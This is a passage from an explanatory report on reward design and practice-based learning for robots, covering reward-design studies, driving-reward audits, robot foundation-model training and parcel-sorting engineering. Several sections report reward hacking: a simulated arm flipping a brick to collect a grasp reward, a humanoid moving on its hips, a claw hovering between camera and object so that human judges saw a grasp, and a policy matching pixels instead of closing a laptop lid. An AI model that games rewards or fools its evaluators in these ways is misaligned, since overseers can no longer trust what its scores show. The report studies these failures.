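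Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. One participant said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the creature would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The participant still gave that state a reward of 0.5, and the resulting reward function failed when food and water were far apart.

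### Rewards that suit only one training method

A reward can encode the right task and still work only with the training method or settings its designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, like a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. In their example, a participant tried rewards of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, in the order of the table above, but chose −5, 15, 5 and 100. The researchers trained policies on both sets with DDQN, a standard method in which a neural network estimates the return of each action. Across 5,000 attempts, or a million steps, the creature was free of hunger for an average of 138,092 steps when trained on the discarded reward and 1,031 when trained on the chosen one.

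Among the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, the researchers judged that 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward. They counted a reward as overfitted if an earlier one by the same participant did better by at least 20,000 steps with any of three standard methods. This test is loose because it doesn't account for the method and settings the participant had used, so it cannot distinguish a reward tuned too closely to them from one that was a poor choice all along.

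A larger experiment, without participants, gives firmer evidence. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with a simple learner that keeps its estimates in a table, and ranked the functions by the task metric. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing how far each update moves the learner's estimates gave a correlation of 0.11. For 107 reward functions that participants had written, the correlations between rankings from four training methods ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

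Each result averages only ten runs, so random variation probably lowers these correlations somewhat. But the biggest differences held up in repeat runs. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. In 1,000 further runs, it averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99.

Overfitted rewards make comparisons between training methods unreliable. If researchers tune a reward with one method and then use it to test another, the comparison favors the first method. The same bias affects experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether performance drops.

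These findings all come from one grid problem in which the participants, mostly students, had an hour to choose four numbers. A robotics engineer may have months to notice a mistake, but may also have a dozen terms to weigh and no way to calculate the best policy for them. The grid problem also came with an agreed task metric, which many robot tasks lack.

### An audit of driving rewards

Published rewards have had more time and scrutiny than the rewards in the experiment. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, including all those they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely, usually writing to the authors for missing details, and developed eight checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, but failing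 any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping. Of the 8 studied closely, none discussed whether it changed the best policy |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| How much crash risk does it accept? | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
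| Have policies found a loophole? | No disastrous ones, though one racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | 9 of 10 did |

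The first paper on CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how a reward's weights determine how much progress offsets a crash. Its reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 points if the car moves fully into the other lane, but only 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which 0.02 millimetres of progress would offset.

On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and then crashes halfway in the wrong lane scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501. A parked car scores 0, and a car that arrives scores 1,003. The crash itself barely lowers the score, but training still discourages it somewhat because it ends the drive and the car loses the points for the second half.

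Two of the nine rewards did score the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues could calculate their break-even crash rates. If $p$ is the share of drives that arrive, driving and staying parked tie when

$$p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

where each $G$ is the total reward for that outcome. The strictest reward came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and for every step with a change of speed. A collision at $v$ metres per second costs 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points. A typical drive covers 40 metres in about 30 seconds and scores −31 if the car arrives. Staying parked until time runs out scores −120, and crashing halfway at average speed scores about −2,342. (The audit's appendix prints −516 for the crash, but its final answer follows only from the larger figure.) The two options tie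 at $p$ = 0.962, or about 25 arrivals for each crash. Since each drive is so short, that comes to one collision per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often.

A realistic crash penalty could stop a car from learning to drive, because an untrained policy crashes constantly and would do best by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding this by starting training from a policy that already drives fairly well. The penalty can also start small and grow to its true size, much like the staged penalties that Freitag and colleagues later tested.

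The audit covers few rewards, all from 2021 or earlier. One of the seven that favoured the crash was for a racing game, where safety hardly matters. Knox and colleagues also had to assume speeds and route lengths that some papers did not give. Above all, they tested the rewards rather than the cars. They suspect that they found no disastrous loopholes because the designers had worked by trial and error, and would have changed the reward if they had seen a car exploit one. If so, the rewards may be free of such loopholes only in the conditions the designers observed. They also suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the ones they used for tuning, which gives it more time to find new loopholes.

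### Scoring a reward without training a policy

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' eight checks. It described some of those checks as impractical to carry out by hand in a setting as complex as traffic.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the second check, on the ranking of drives, into a score. A person ranks some example attempts, the computer ranks the same attempts by their return, and the score measures how well the two orders agree. If neither ranking has ties, it is

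$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders.

Knox's driving example has four options: arriving, staying parked, crashing, and a policy that crashes in one drive out of ten. The reward ranks that policy above staying parked. If a person would rather leave the car parked, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A designer can add safe hints through potential-based shaping without changing the score, as long as all the attempts start from the same range of situations.

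In a test with 11 practitioners on the hungry and thirsty creature, having this score raised by 41% the rate at which they picked a reward that trained a good policy. But *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) points out that the participants only had to choose between two finished rewards, which is easier than writing one. The score also covers only the attempts that someone thought to include. A designer who has never seen an arm rock back and forth to collect a progress bonus will probably not include that behaviour.

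### What the collected cases can show

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Sixteen are newly documented and told by the researchers involved. Most of the 26 concern games or language models, and only three involve robots.

The collection cannot show how often rewards go wrong, because nobody counted the projects in which nothing surprising happened. It also favours striking behaviour, since nobody would submit a failure such as an arm that keeps still because its reward penalises movement too heavily. Minor failures may be much more common than the published stories suggest, since researchers often fix them during development and barely mention them. Some flaws last longer. The walking reward that BIRD's humanoids scored well on by flailing was already part of a published benchmark.

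Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment leaves a way around the task, and acknowledge that the two overlap. They class cases where a human judge is fooled as flawed rewards, but these deserve separate treatment because the remedy is to change what the judge can see.

### Flawed rewards: stacking bricks

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated arm that had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a sparse reward for a finished stack, so the researchers added rewards for reaching the brick and for grasping it.

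The researchers intended the grasping reward to make the arm lift the brick. In one version, they calculated it from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead. If a reward depends on the height of a point on the underside, for example, turning the brick upside down raises that point without any lifting. In the final version, the arm earns the reward only when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, which the researchers say is possible only if the arm is holding it.

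The paper also mentions two other failures. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. In its bin task, robosuite avoids this problem by letting the attempt continue after a success.

The final reward filled the gap between the stages:

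| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Approaching the brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as the fingers get closer |
| Brick lifted | 0.25 |
| Carrying it to the other brick | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it gets closer |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

With only the grasping and stacking rewards, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching sped up this learning, but the arm still did not learn to stack. It learned the whole task only with the full version of the reward.

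The researchers also found a way to train the arm without the extra reward terms. They started each attempt at a random point along the path of a policy that could already stack, so the arm often began close to success. The sparse reward was then enough, and every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps, less than an hour of practice for 16 simulated robots. A demonstrator can supply the starting points instead, so this is another way for demonstrations to replace shaping, as they did in the 2017 hammering experiment. The method requires a person or program that can already do the task.

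*AI Finds A Way* describes a robot case with a flawed reward that nobody managed to fix. A method called PAIRED trains two learners and a third program that sets their tasks. The third program earns more reward the further the first learner outscores the second, which is meant to steer it toward tasks that are possible but that the second learner has not yet mastered. When researchers tried this on a simulated robot, the third program could change the resistance of the joints during an attempt. It appeared to apply much stronger forces to the second learner and make the task easy for the first. This widened the gap in scores without teaching the second learner anything useful, and training failed. The researchers never fully worked out how the program could tell the two learners apart.

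### Shortcuts in the simulator: walking without feet

A standard test for simulated humanoids is to move forward as fast as possible. The simulator normally ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier, because an attempt that continued after a fall would mix the reward for good walking with the penalties for thrashing on the floor.

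Batra and colleagues removed the height limit on purpose. They used their training method, PPGA, which rewards variety, to look for as many different gaits as possible. They classified each gait by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and assumed that a share near zero was impossible because the robot needed its feet to stand. Without the limit, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

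Restoring the height limit would rule out this gait, but Batra and colleagues had no reason to restore it because they wanted to see what the limit was preventing. The gait is therefore a weak example of reward hacking, since the robot did well by their own measure of variety. It is better evidence of how much a walking reward depends on rules outside the reward, just as BRUCE's reward depends on the rule that a fall ends the attempt.

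Another search method had already found something similar with a six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet. Dharna and colleagues conclude from such repeated cases that the problem is not specific to any one training method. Two cases are weak evidence for that, but the reasoning is sound, because any method that searches widely enough can find a movement that the rules allow.

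### Fooled judges: the claw and the camera

The third robot case in *AI Finds A Way* comes from a 2017 experiment on learning a reward from people's preferences. A simulated claw had to grasp an object. People compared short clips of its attempts, and their choices were used to train the reward model.

The people judging the clips saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it seemed to be holding the object but wasn't touching it. Some early movements happened to put the claw there, people preferred those clips, and training made such movements more frequent. Hovering in the right place is also much easier to learn than gripping. None of this requires an intention to deceive, although accounts of this case often say that the robot tricked its judges.

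The researchers fixed the problem without changing the training method, by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. People could then see that the claw was too close to the camera to be holding anything. More comparisons from the original viewpoint would not have exposed the error, because the people making them believed they were looking at a grasp.

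## Trials on physical robots: demonstrations alone against added practice

The 2017 hammering experiment in a simulator showed that demonstrations and a sparse reward can work well together. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence took a similar approach with RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"). Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used it to teach a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes, and compared the policy before and after practice on physical robots.

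### How RECAP works

Amin and colleagues first train two networks, a policy and a value function, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The value function uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate how many more steps the robot needs to finish. They then train the policy further on demonstrations of the task it will practise.

Next, the robot attempts the task. Sometimes it works alone, and sometimes an operator watches and takes over by remote control when it makes a mistake. A person labels every attempt as a success or a failure. The value function then trains on all the data for the task, including the failures.

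The value function is used for credit assignment, which means working out which movements caused the result. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that picks up the portafilter at a bad angle may fail only later, when it tries to insert it. The label at the end doesn't identify the grasp as the mistake, but a good value function's estimate drops as soon as the grasp goes wrong.

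For each movement, the program calculates an advantage, which measures how much better things went over the next second than the value function predicted:

$$A_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+49} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $V$ is minus the estimated number of steps left, each ordinary step has a reward of −1, and the robot takes 50 steps a second. If the estimate falls from 2,000 steps to 1,900 in one second, the advantage is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = 50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If the estimate fell only to 1,980, the advantage would be −30. This is the same calculation as potential-based shaping without discounting, except that the potential comes from data instead of a designer's guess.

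Finally, the policy trains by imitation on all the recordings, with a short text added to its input, much like the quality labels in π0.7's data. The text is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The threshold makes about 40% of the practice data positive for most tasks, but only about 10% for T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow. An operator's corrections always count as positive. When the robot is working, the program always supplies the positive text.

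The cycle of practice and training can repeat. Each time, both networks restart from their pretrained versions, which Amin and colleagues found helps prevent drift.

### A reward without progress bonuses

The full reward function is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on the last step of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{on the last step of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{on every other step} \end{cases}$$

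Amin and colleagues call this reward sparse. It gives no points for partial progress, such as grasping a sleeve or grinding the coffee, but it penalizes time, so it does not quite meet this report's definition of sparse. They used the same formula for every task.

The only number to choose is $C_{\text{fail}}$, and it has to be large. A box attempt can last 600 seconds, or 30,000 steps. If $C_{\text{fail}}$ were 10,000, failing immediately would score higher than succeeding in five minutes, because a five-minute success loses about 15,000 points.

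Most of the design work shifts to defining success. People rate each attempt on several measures of quality, and the researchers combine the ratings into a yes-or-no label. In one experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. The shirt started in a position from which the demonstration-trained policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers corrected this specific error by changing what counted as success, without adding a reward term for collars.

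### Results on laundry, espresso and boxes

The most useful baseline is the same model after pretraining and task demonstrations but before practice. Throughput here means successful completions per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

| Task | Time limit | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up by about 50% |
| Folding a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
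| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Folding, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Throughput about doubled |

The final policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except the button-up shirt, which Amin and colleagues chose as one of the hardest of 11 types of laundry. These policies also beat three pretrained models that had no further training on the task, including the company's earlier π0.5. Practice didn't help steadily on every task, since throughput on boxes fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

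The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for practice, because each of its two rounds used 300 attempts and no human corrections. Each round on boxes combined 600 attempts by the robot on its own with 360 that included corrections, so the effect of practice alone is unknown. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly fix large mistakes, because a person taking over disrupts the task and even experts can't reliably improve details such as overall speed.

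The researchers also trained policies on the T-shirt recordings with two other methods: one that copies movements with a high advantage more heavily than the rest, and a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Both struggled to improve on the policy from before practice, and the copying method produced a much slower robot. So having more recordings doesn't alone explain RECAP's gain. However, the copying method started from a model pretrained by ordinary imitation, so part of the difference may come from pretraining.

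### Practising the last few millimetres

RECAP retrains a large model on hundreds of attempts at a time. In March 2026 the same company published a quicker method for short, delicate movements. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) tested it on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger.

For each task, they trained a large model on one to ten hours of teleoperated demonstrations and then froze it. An added network compresses the model's internal features into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". Two much smaller networks use this list during practice. The critic estimates the return, and the actor edits the movements that the large model proposes. The actor's training minimises

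$$-Q(x, a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the token plus the robot's joint or hand position, $a$ is the actor's chunk of ten movements, $\tilde{a}$ is the large model's proposal, and $Q$ is the critic's estimate. The second term penalises large edits. Removing it hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method, because the actor then had to search through all possible movements.

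The reward is fully sparse. An operator gives 1 point when the robot succeeds, and everything else scores 0. Only discounting makes a faster success worth more. The robot chooses ten movements at a time, so it reaches the reward in about a tenth as many decisions. Two rival methods that chose one movement at a time failed to learn the Ethernet task.

The robot practised only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task, for 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. Xu and colleagues tested each policy on the hardest phase with 50 attempts per task. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and luck is unlikely to explain so large a gain over that many attempts. The large model was already reliable with the charger and the Ethernet cable, but practice made the hardest phase of those tasks about three times faster.

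On the Ethernet task, practice also achieved what copying the demonstrations could not have. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives median times, at 50 steps a second, of 228 steps (about 4.6 seconds) for the large model, 146 steps (about 2.9 seconds) for expert operators and 66 steps (about 1.3 seconds) after practice. Half of the practised attempts were faster than every demonstration. When the connector caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it into place, which no operator had done in the demonstrations.

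Xu and colleagues also trained the large model on its demonstrations plus the human corrections from the practice sessions. On the Ethernet task, this policy succeeded about as often as the policy trained with practice but was slower. They did not report the same comparison for the screw task, so corrections alone might have produced some of the rise from 20% to 65%.

### When more simulated demonstrations stopped helping

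Neither of Physical Intelligence's studies tested how much the robot would have gained from more demonstrations instead of practice. In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with a humanoid that had to walk to a bowl and pick it up. They used a scripted controller to record up to 150,000 demonstrations, or about 650 hours, in a similar number of virtual scenes. They then let the policy cloned from these demonstrations practise, with a reward of 1 for fetching the bowl and 0 otherwise.

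| Training | Success in simulation | Success on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations | 40% | – |
| 50,000 demonstrations | 67% | – |
| 150,000 demonstrations | 67% | 56.7% |
| 150,000 demonstrations and practice | 83% | 73.3% |

The gain from practice in simulation is fairly secure because each policy had 100 test attempts, although the researchers used those same tests to choose the best saved version of each policy. On the physical robot, successes rose from 17 in 30 attempts to 22 in 30, which could be luck. The physical robot never practised, so these trials show that the benefits of simulated practice can carry over to hardware.

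The policy probably plateaued at 67% because it can't always tell when the scripted controller would have changed stage. The controller knows the bowl's exact position and moves through fixed stages, such as reaching, descending and closing the gripper, while the policy sees only the current camera images and the robot's body position. Before practice, the robot often tried to grasp the bowl from too far away. After practice, it walked closer first. When the robot started within reach of the bowl, practice made almost no difference, with 16 successes in 22 physical attempts before and 17 after.

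A smoother controller or a policy that remembers earlier images might therefore have raised the plateau. Rayyan and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They preferred practice because it needed only a success signal, whereas a better controller would need hand-tuning for each task.

The benefit of practice also depended on the demonstrations. Practice raised the success rate of the policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations from 40% to only 42% at best. The training method compares eight attempts from the same starting position, so the policy learns nothing when all eight succeed or all eight fail. Rayyan and colleagues suggest that the weaker policy failed all eight too often. But if it had a 40% chance of success from every starting position, all eight attempts would fail in only $0.6^8$, or about 2%, of groups. Their explanation works only if the policy nearly always failed from some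 positions and nearly always succeeded from others.

A separate policy for many kinds of object also started with a success rate of about 40%, after 350,000 demonstrations, and practice raised it to 62%. Its practice used twice as many groups, so the two cases aren't fully comparable. Still, the variety of the demonstrations may matter more for later practice than the success rate they produce.

### What practice costs on hardware

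FetchMan's method would be very slow on a physical robot. Each update uses 256 attempts, and the demonstrations averaged about 16 seconds, so one update would take more than an hour of continuous movement. Someone would also have to return the robot and the bowl to exactly the same positions before each of the eight attempts in a group, which Rayyan and colleagues consider infeasible.

Even with efficient methods, most of the training time produces no robot data. In the Ethernet experiment, two hours of training produced 15 minutes of data, and Physical Intelligence attributes the remaining time to resets and other overhead. Failed attempts also wear out the robot and its surroundings. A humanoid needs extra supervision because it has to recover its balance safely after a failure, and some of the clumsy behaviour of early training would be unsafe outside a simulator.

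RECAP still needs people to label results, correct mistakes and reset the scene. With RL Token, an operator also decides during training when to switch from the large model to the practised policy. Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models could take over some of this work, but errors in those models would then affect what a physical robot learns.

An hour of practice may take as much of an operator's time as an hour of recording demonstrations, so a fair comparison of the two would have to count the operator's time as well as the robot's.

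### Practice inside a learned video simulator

One way to reduce these burdens is to let the policy practise in a learned video simulator, often called a world model. The simulator is a network that takes the current camera images and a proposed movement and generates video of what would happen next. Nobody has to write equations for cloth or friction, and a reset takes no labour.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, combined a learned simulator with real practice on five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. They started with the policy π0.5 and gave it 25 demonstrations of each. In each of two rounds, the physical robot made 50 attempts at each kind of task, and the researchers trained the simulator on the recordings. The policy then made 500 simulated attempts at each. A reward model selected the simulated attempts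 that looked successful, and the policy learned to copy these and its real successes.

The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. A version that copied only its real successes, from the same number of real attempts, gained 11.6 points less, so most of the improvement, about 28 points, did not require the simulator.

Learned simulators tend to show success too often, because most of their training videos show people succeeding. Guo and colleagues replayed the movements from 50 short clips, 30 of successful interactions and 20 of failures. A simulator trained on demonstrations alone showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. Training on the robot's own attempts cut this to 1, while the number of successes shown as failures rose from 2 to 4. A policy trained in a simulator that shows failures as successes could learn to use a poor grasp. Avoiding this took real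 failures from the same tasks, so the simulator reduced the need for physical practice but did not remove it. Guo and colleagues have not shown that the simulator would be accurate on other tasks.

Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, used no physical practice. Their policy generates a video of the task being done and the movements meant to do it, but the two often don't match. As the policy trained on demonstrations, the share of its videos that ended in success rose from 18% to 50%. A separate, frozen simulator predicted that the movements would succeed 6% to 13% of the time.

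The researchers used this disagreement as a reward. The policy loses points for every difference in pixels between its own video and the simulator's prediction, and for differences between the final predicted image and a picture of the goal. Training changes only the part of the policy that produces movements. Tests on a physical arm gave these results:

| Task | Demonstrations only | With simulated practice |
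|---|---|---|
| Closing a laptop | 11 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Putting a toy duck in a basket | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into position | 21 of 90 | 44 of 90 |
| Stacking four cups | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Average success rate | 43.4% | 75.1% |

π0.5 averaged 61.4% after training on the same demonstrations. That comparison says less about practice, since π0.5 is a different network and did not practise. The gain from 43.4% to 75.1% is stronger evidence because the policy and its demonstrations stayed the same.

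Qiao and colleagues also found a possible sign of reward hacking. On the laptop task, the reward kept rising during practice, but the success rate in the simulator peaked after about ten updates and then fell. They suggest that the policy had moved into situations the simulator predicted poorly. It may also have learned to match pixels without closing the lid, since a lid left slightly open changes only a small part of the image. The success rate came from the simulator's images, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

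### Could more data have done the same?

Someone who favours collecting more data can accept all these results and still doubt that practice was necessary. Every policy here started from demonstrations that had already made it fairly competent, and FetchMan's weakest policy gained almost nothing from practice. In several comparisons, the practised policy also learned from more recordings of the physical robot:

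| Comparison | Same real-robot data? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP before and after practice | No | Hundreds of extra attempts per round, and corrections on some tasks |
| RECAP and two other training methods | Yes | Pretraining, for at least one method |
| RL Token and the large model alone | No | 15 minutes to 5 hours of extra robot data |
| RL Token and training on corrections | Partly | Only RL Token used the robot's own attempts |
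| FetchMan before and after practice | Yes, none | Extra simulated attempts |
| VLAW and copying real successes | Yes | Extra attempts in a learned simulator |
| Qiao and colleagues' policy before and after practice | Yes | Extra attempts in a learned simulator |

Physical Intelligence ran all the RECAP and RL Token trials, chose the tasks, and had its own staff judge success. University researchers led the other three studies, but some of their physical tests had only 22 or 30 attempts per policy.

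Existing recordings may also contain some of what a robot would learn through practice. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on successful teleoperation attempts and on the failed ones that laboratories usually discard. The planner estimated how likely each possible next step was to work, and the robot followed the most promising plan. This improved success rates without any practice. GEN-1's results can't separate the effect of data from that of practice, since it had both more data and reinforcement learning.

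The data-first reply is less convincing about speed. More recordings from the same Ethernet operators would probably not have taught the robot to work faster than all of them, though faster demonstrations, made by hand instead of by remote control, might have. FetchMan provides the most direct evidence against the reply on success rates. Tripling the demonstrations from 50,000 to 150,000 did not raise the success rate, while practice raised it by 16 percentage points. However, all the demonstrations came from one scripted controller with a known flaw.

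None of these studies compared practice on a physical robot with an equal amount of time spent recording more demonstrations. The screw task would be a good place to make that comparison. Two teams could start from the policy that succeeded 20% of the time. One would spend ten hours recording new demonstrations, including ones from the angles where the robot usually fails, and the other would spend ten hours supervising practice, counting the time for resets.

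## Robots at work: what is learned and what is engineered

A robot at a customer's site has to be worth what it costs to run, which depends on more than its policy. Conventional software turns the policy's choices into motor commands, separate circuits limit speed and force, and people step in when the robot fails. When Goldberg argues for what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", he is mostly talking about these surrounding parts.

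### How engineering could produce data

Goldberg uses the phrase for methods that work step by step from geometry and physics, so that engineers can fully understand them and often guarantee what they will do. He starts from the chicken-and-egg problem that Pathak described, in which robots need data from paid work to become good enough to do that work. He proposes choosing a narrow job, such as sorting parcels, in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay nearly the same. The robot uses learning to handle the varied objects, engineering makes the rest reliable, and a customer pays for the result. The robot also records its work, and the recordings are used to improve it and prepare it for similar jobs. Goldberg calls this cycle a data flywheel. Ambi has moved from sorting parcels to stacking them, and Waymo's taxis have moved on to merging onto highways.

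In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg points out that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data. A parcel-sorting robot produces data no faster, but its customer covers the cost.

The argument holds only if engineering makes a robot that can be sold sooner than learning alone would, and if recordings from one narrow job are useful for other jobs.

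### One parcel and four modules

A simplified example is an arm that picks parcels out of a heap with suction cups and drops each one into the right sack. It is simplified because Goldberg lists conventional methods that Ambi and Waymo use but does not describe how they fit together. Two learned networks handle the part of the task that varies from parcel to parcel, and conventional modules do the rest. One network estimates the distance to each point in the camera images, and the other picks a spot for the suction cups.

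**Filtering sensor noise.** Distance estimates contain stray points, for instance where shiny tape reflects a lamp. A method called RANSAC finds the parcel's flat top by picking three points at random, fitting a plane through them and counting how many other points lie within a couple of millimetres of it. It repeats this and keeps the plane with the most points near it. If 70% of the points belong to the top, three random points will all belong to it 34% of the time, so eleven tries give a 99% chance of picking at least one such set.

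If the parcel is moving on a belt, a Kalman filter combines a prediction of its position with the camera's measurement:

$$\hat{x} = x_p + K\,(z - x_p), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

Here $x_p$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the measured one, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_z$ are their typical errors. Suppose the position predicted from the belt's speed is 500 millimetres, with a typical error of 4, and the camera measures 510, with a typical error of 2. Then $K$ is 0.8 and the estimate is 508 millimetres, with a typical error of 1.8, which is smaller than that of either source alone.

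**Inverse kinematics.** The arm now has a target for its hand and needs joint angles that will put the hand there. For a flat arm with two links of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$, the bend $\theta$ at the elbow follows from the distance $d$ to the target:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d^2 - l_1^2 - l_2^2}{2\,l_1 l_2}$$

An arm with two half-metre links has to bend about 90 degrees at the elbow to reach a parcel 71 centimetres away. For a parcel 1.1 metres away, the formula gives a cosine of 1.42. No angle has a cosine greater than 1, so the software can reject that grasp before the arm moves. Real arms have more joints and more complicated formulas, but the principle is the same.

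**Motion planning** finds a way to move the arm to its final joint angles without hitting anything. One common kind of planner tries random arm positions, discards any in which the arm would overlap the machine's frame or a neighbouring sack, and links the others into a path. The path will avoid the frame every time if the planner's map of the frame is right.

**Feedback control.** A controller then keeps each joint on the planned path. The most common type, called PID, sets the motor's effort $u$ from the error $e$, the gap between the planned angle and the measured one:

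$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

When the arm lifts a heavy parcel, it sags below its target position. The $K_p$ term pushes the arm back up in proportion to the gap, but on its own it would leave the arm slightly low, because the push disappears when the gap closes. The $K_i$ term grows as long as a gap remains, which removes the sag. The $K_d$ term slows the correction as the gap shrinks, so the arm does not overshoot.

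Engineers can test the planner on ten thousand recorded heaps of parcels without running the arm. If the arm starts dropping parcels after a camera change, they can check the distance estimates against a laser scan and leave the other modules alone. With one large network, the same fault might require new training data and retesting everything the robot does.

Modules also have drawbacks. If six stages each work 99.9% of the time, the chain works about 99.4% of the time. Each stage also passes on only what its designers expected the next one to need. If the grasping network outputs only a point and an angle, the planner can't allow for a bag that looked ready to tear. A network trained to go straight from images to movements can use anything in the image.

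### What Ambi's machines have learned

Ambi is the best-documented case of the flywheel. *PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, reports that the company had deployed over 80 parcel-sorting machines, and that by January 2025 the machines had recorded more than 200,000 hours of work. Goldberg's figure of 22 years of robot data in four years comes from that total. He puts the number of parcels at over 100 million, which works out to about 500 per hour of work, or one every seven seconds.

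Goldberg also reports that the machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. If "a few" means three, the machines handle about 99.4% of parcels without dropping them. This estimate is rough because the two totals may not cover exactly the same period.

Ambi started its data flywheel with a grasping system trained in simulation rather than on real data, even though Goldberg considers simulation unreliable for handling objects. Suction on a parcel may be one of the easier contacts to simulate, and the system had to learn only part of the job because engineered modules handled the rest.

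Ambi then used recordings from the working machines to train PRIME-1, a network that learns to reconstruct one camera's view from another's. After further training, it estimated distances with 19% less error than the model Ambi had been using, and predicted whether a grasp would succeed with 16% less error. The fleet's data therefore improved the learned parts, but these figures measure errors in estimates, and Satish and colleagues give no drop rates for the old and new models. PRIME-1 also learned from images rather than movements, so its 20,000 hours of data are not equivalent to 20,000 hours of demonstrations.

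Two other results complicate Goldberg's argument. Ambi had used only about a tenth of its recordings because of the cost of computing, so it was not short of data at that point. And when Satish and colleagues pretrained the network on public image sets instead of Ambi's own images, its error in estimating distance was 23% higher. That is good evidence that parcel data helps a robot handle parcels, but by the same reasoning, a robot that folds laundry may benefit little from data on 100 million parcels.

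### Taxis, laundry, online orders and car parts

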